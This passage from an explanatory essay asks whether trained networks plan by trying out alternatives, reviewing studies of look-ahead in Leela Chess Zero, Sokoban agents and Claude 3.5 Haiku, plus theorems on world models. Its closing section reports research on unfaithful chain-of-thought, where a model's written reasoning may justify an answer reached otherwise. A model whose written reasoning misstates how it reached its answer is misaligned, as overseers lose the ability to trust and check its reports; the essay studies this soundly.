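The language models in Qin and colleagues' study combined stored family relationships to answer a question, but they did not have to choose an action. Craik's organism tries out several actions in its model and takes the best one. The 2025 definition by Li and colleagues leaves out this ability.

To show that a network tries out alternatives internally, researchers would have to find activations that represent future states, show that these depend on a supposed action, and change the network's choice by altering them. They would also have to show that the network represents at least two options and that its choice depends on the predicted outcome of each. Otherwise, the network might have settled on a destination immediately and kept representing it, like a driver on the ring line with "South" written on a card, rather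 than comparing alternatives, like a driver who turns the dial both ways and counts the stops.

### Two moves ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for representations of future moves in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine of the time. They left out the engine's hand-written search procedure, which tries out moves explicitly, and studied only the network that proposes moves. This network receives one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass through 15 layers. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

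The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4. The knight's move makes sense only because of the rook's move, which is the third move counting both players' turns.

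For each puzzle, the researchers found a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the changed board. In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the winning move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. The equivalent figure for the most influential of the other squares was a fall from 50 to 37 percent. (The comparison leaves out the first move's square and the changed one.)

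Leela passes information between squares through "attention" weights, which determine how much each square takes from each of the others. One of these weights often carries information from the third move's square back to the first's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million that Leela computes for each position, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 percent. Other parts of the network follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks, and seem to help compute what a piece could do from its future square. A probe read the third move with 92 percent accuracy in Leela and 15 percent in an untrained copy.

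Leela therefore represents a future move in these puzzles, and its choice of move depends on that representation. But each puzzle has a single best line of play, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines. They also chose positions where looking ahead was likely to matter, so the result doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

### Two good lines

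Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, came closer to testing whether a network compares alternatives. He collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two roughly equal lines of play a probability of around one half. He then replaced the activations for one square at a time, as Jenner and colleagues had done. Disrupting the square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move.

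Part of this effect is automatic, because the probabilities must add up to one, so whatever lowers the probability of one line favours the other. But if, for both lines, damaging information about the later moves makes Leela less likely to choose the first move, then its choice depends partly on where the two lines lead. This is a comparison in a weak sense. It does not show that Leela evaluates one line, stores the result and then evaluates the other, and a single pass through the layers may well process both at once.

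Cruz also found fainter traces of the fifth and seventh moves. The parts of the network involved depended on the pattern of squares in the puzzle, for example, on whether the opponent captures on the square where the first piece landed. He acknowledges that he can't tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### A winning move found and lost

Looking ahead is of little use to an organism that doesn't act on the result, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela often doesn't. For each layer, they skipped the contributions of all later layers and read off the move the network would play. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle or late layer but not in the final output. They call these "forgotten puzzles" and found 8,648 that met criteria like Jenner and colleagues', compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

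The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square remained important, and probes could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of the puzzles, and Leela chose a quiet move in 68 percent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. They tested this by changing the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on Leela's choice of move. Leela then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles but failed some that it had previously solved.

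The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. When the researchers gave it the positions after the winning move and after Leela's preferred move, it rated the first higher in 97 percent of forgotten puzzles. So the network can usually identify the better outcome if it is given both positions. The engine's search procedure supplies those positions, and with enough search the engine finds the winning move in forgotten puzzles. In these cases, the network's internal look-ahead does not replace an explicit trial of alternatives.

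### Planning a route in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. "Model-free" means the network's designers gave it no separate part for predicting what its actions would do. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

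Bush and colleagues hold that a planner must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. To test whether their agent formed plans, they trained probes to read, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the arrows became more accurate predictions of its later actions, so it was improving the plan before acting on it.

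For the third requirement, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for the first step to the activations at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In the control attempts, they added random directions instead.

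| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Control | Box takes the long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Much like the peg in the ring line's dial, the "never" marks close a route inside the model while it remains open in the world. But the test is easier than a real detour because the experimenters also pointed the agent towards the other route.

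The evidence for evaluation is weaker, and Bush and colleagues describe it as qualitative. In some of their examples, the agent marks an obvious route, then drops it as impossible and marks a longer one. In others, it reassigns the boxes to different targets.

### How a path grows and dies back

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network has a grid of activations for each direction of movement, in which a high value on a square means "push a box from here in this direction". The weights that connect these grids apply the same rules to every square. One rule spreads a high value in the "right" grid to the next square on the right, where a box ends up after such a push. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore say that the weights contain part of a learned transition model.

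Suppose a box is at the left end of a corridor and a wall blocks the fourth square. The "right" marks spread from the first square to the second and third. The wall produces negative values, which spread back and erase the marks. A weaker path, perhaps one that turns down at the second square, can then replace the erased one. Paths also grow backwards from the targets, and where two paths conflict, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

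These grids affect how well the agent plays. When the researchers erased what 59 path grids had stored from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percentage points. It fell by 41.3 points when they did this to only 37 path grids, chosen at random, and by 10.5 points when they did it to the 37 other grids.

Of the trained networks described here, this one does the most of what Craik wanted. It represents its own possible actions, extends them by a rule that matches the game, and drops a bad route without actually pushing a box into a wall. Its rules also aren't tied to particular squares, as Mitchell worried Othello-GPT's were. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

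However, it mostly marks routes on a map of the current board rather than simulating a series of future boards. The route with the highest activations survives, and nobody has found a step that scores and compares two finished plans. The network's design also helps, since its activations have the same grid layout as the game. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

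### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey reported a simpler kind of preparation in a language model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" before the second line began, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

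These interventions show that the model represents a future target word and builds the line towards it. Two candidate words were active together, but that is not evidence that the model composed a line for each and picked the better one. A verse about a carrot may simply activate "rabbit" more strongly.

### Must a good controller contain a model?

Two theorems approach the question from the other direction, by asking what follows from success. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the first in 1970, in a paper whose title claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In their setting, a regulator responds to a system's state, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. A good regulator keeps the outcome as constant as possible. Entropy measures how far it falls short:

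$$H=-\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

where *p(z)* is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero if the outcome never varies.

Suppose that half of all days are cold and half are mild. With the heating on, a room reaches 20 degrees on a cold day and 28 on a mild day. With it off, the room reaches 12 degrees on a cold day and 20 on a mild day. A regulator that heats only on cold days always gets 20 degrees, so the entropy of the temperature is zero. If it instead heats with probability one half on cold days and never on mild days, the room is at 20 degrees three-quarters of the time and at 12 degrees the rest, and the entropy rises to 0.81 bits.

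The proof generalises this. If a regulator responds to one state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the response with the more common outcome. If both responses lead to the same outcome, it can drop one without changing the outcome. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call this rule from states to responses a model of the system.

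Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that such a regulator need not act at random. Its rule might assign the same response to every state. If the heating always brought the room to 20 degrees whatever the weather, the best regulator would leave it on all year, and would count as a model of the weather without ever detecting it. The rule also doesn't describe how one state leads to the next, so nobody could use it to predict tomorrow's weather. Li and colleagues add that the theorem relies on premises that real settings are unlikely to meet.

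### Reading the odds from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently capable agent responds to different goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the probabilities of what follows each action. They assume that these probabilities are fixed and that the environment has a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other. The agent must see the full state, have at least two actions and not act at random. For any goal made up of at most *n* steps in order, or a choice between such sequences, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

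In the proof, we give the agent pairs of incompatible goals and record which goal in each pair it pursues. For example, suppose a faulty signal lets a train from East reach South on only 70 percent of attempts. The driver can either sound the horn and then make ten attempts, hoping that at most *k* succeed, or ring the bell and then make ten attempts, hoping that more than *k* succeed.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better choice |
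|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Bell |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Bell |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Horn |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Horn |

A good driver switches from bell to horn between 6 and 7. An observer who knows nothing about the signal can conclude that about seven attempts in ten succeed. The driver can be imperfect, because the closest decision is at *k* = 7, where the wrong choice would reduce her chance of success by 38 percent. Any driver with δ below 0.38 therefore has to get all four decisions right.

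With longer goals, the estimate becomes more precise. If *P* is the true probability of a transition and *P̂* the estimate, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps reveals the probability to within about 7 percentage points, and one that can handle 10,001 steps reveals it to within 0.7 points. But for a transition that happens 1% of the time, the error bound at 101 steps is 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself. A fairly good agent may therefore have learned nothing about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state need not have learned any of the transition probabilities.

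In a test with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

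The theorem seriously challenges Brooks's hope of doing without models, at least for agents that must achieve many long goals. It doesn't apply to his robots, because they had only a few tasks.

The theorem does not show that the agent runs its model forward. It applies to any agent that performs well enough, whatever is inside it. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would qualify, because the odds would be implicit in its entries, even though looking up an action does not involve trying out alternatives. In the proof, the observer poses the alternatives and assembles the model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

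### Working on paper

A language model can also try out alternatives in writing. Each word it produces becomes part of its input, so it can write down where one route leads, then where another leads, and choose after reading both. In CogEval's puzzle with two chests, it might write that room 1 leads to 10 dollars and room 2 leads to 50. Anyone can then read and check the imagined states and the comparison.

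Craik had no objection to outside help of this kind, and noted that with a piece of paper we can do long calculations that would be impossible in our heads. He thought that patterns of excitation in the brain fade with time, and that written and spoken symbols could partly make up for this by acting as a "reinforcing or relay system". For a network with a fixed number of layers per pass, writing provides both a memory and more steps. This may be why GPT-4 did much better on CogEval's shortcut tasks when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

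But the written steps may not produce the answer. A model might arrive at room 2 in its activations and then write a comparison that justifies it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. The answers depended heavily on the text in some tasks and very little in others. The study predates models trained specifically to reason in writing, which may depend on the text to a different degree.

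Sandmann and colleagues liken such training to Leela's. Leela's network learns to match the results of the engine's search, and developers train reasoning models on chains of written steps that led to correct answers. In both cases, the network may learn to give directly an answer that it once needed an explicit trial to find. A reasoning model might then keep writing out the trial even though its answer no longer depends on it. An experimenter could check by changing the recorded outcome of one option, say from 50 dollars to 5, and seeing whether the model now chooses room 1. The puzzle would have to make the model work out the 50 dollars for itself, because otherwise it could reread the correct figure in the question.
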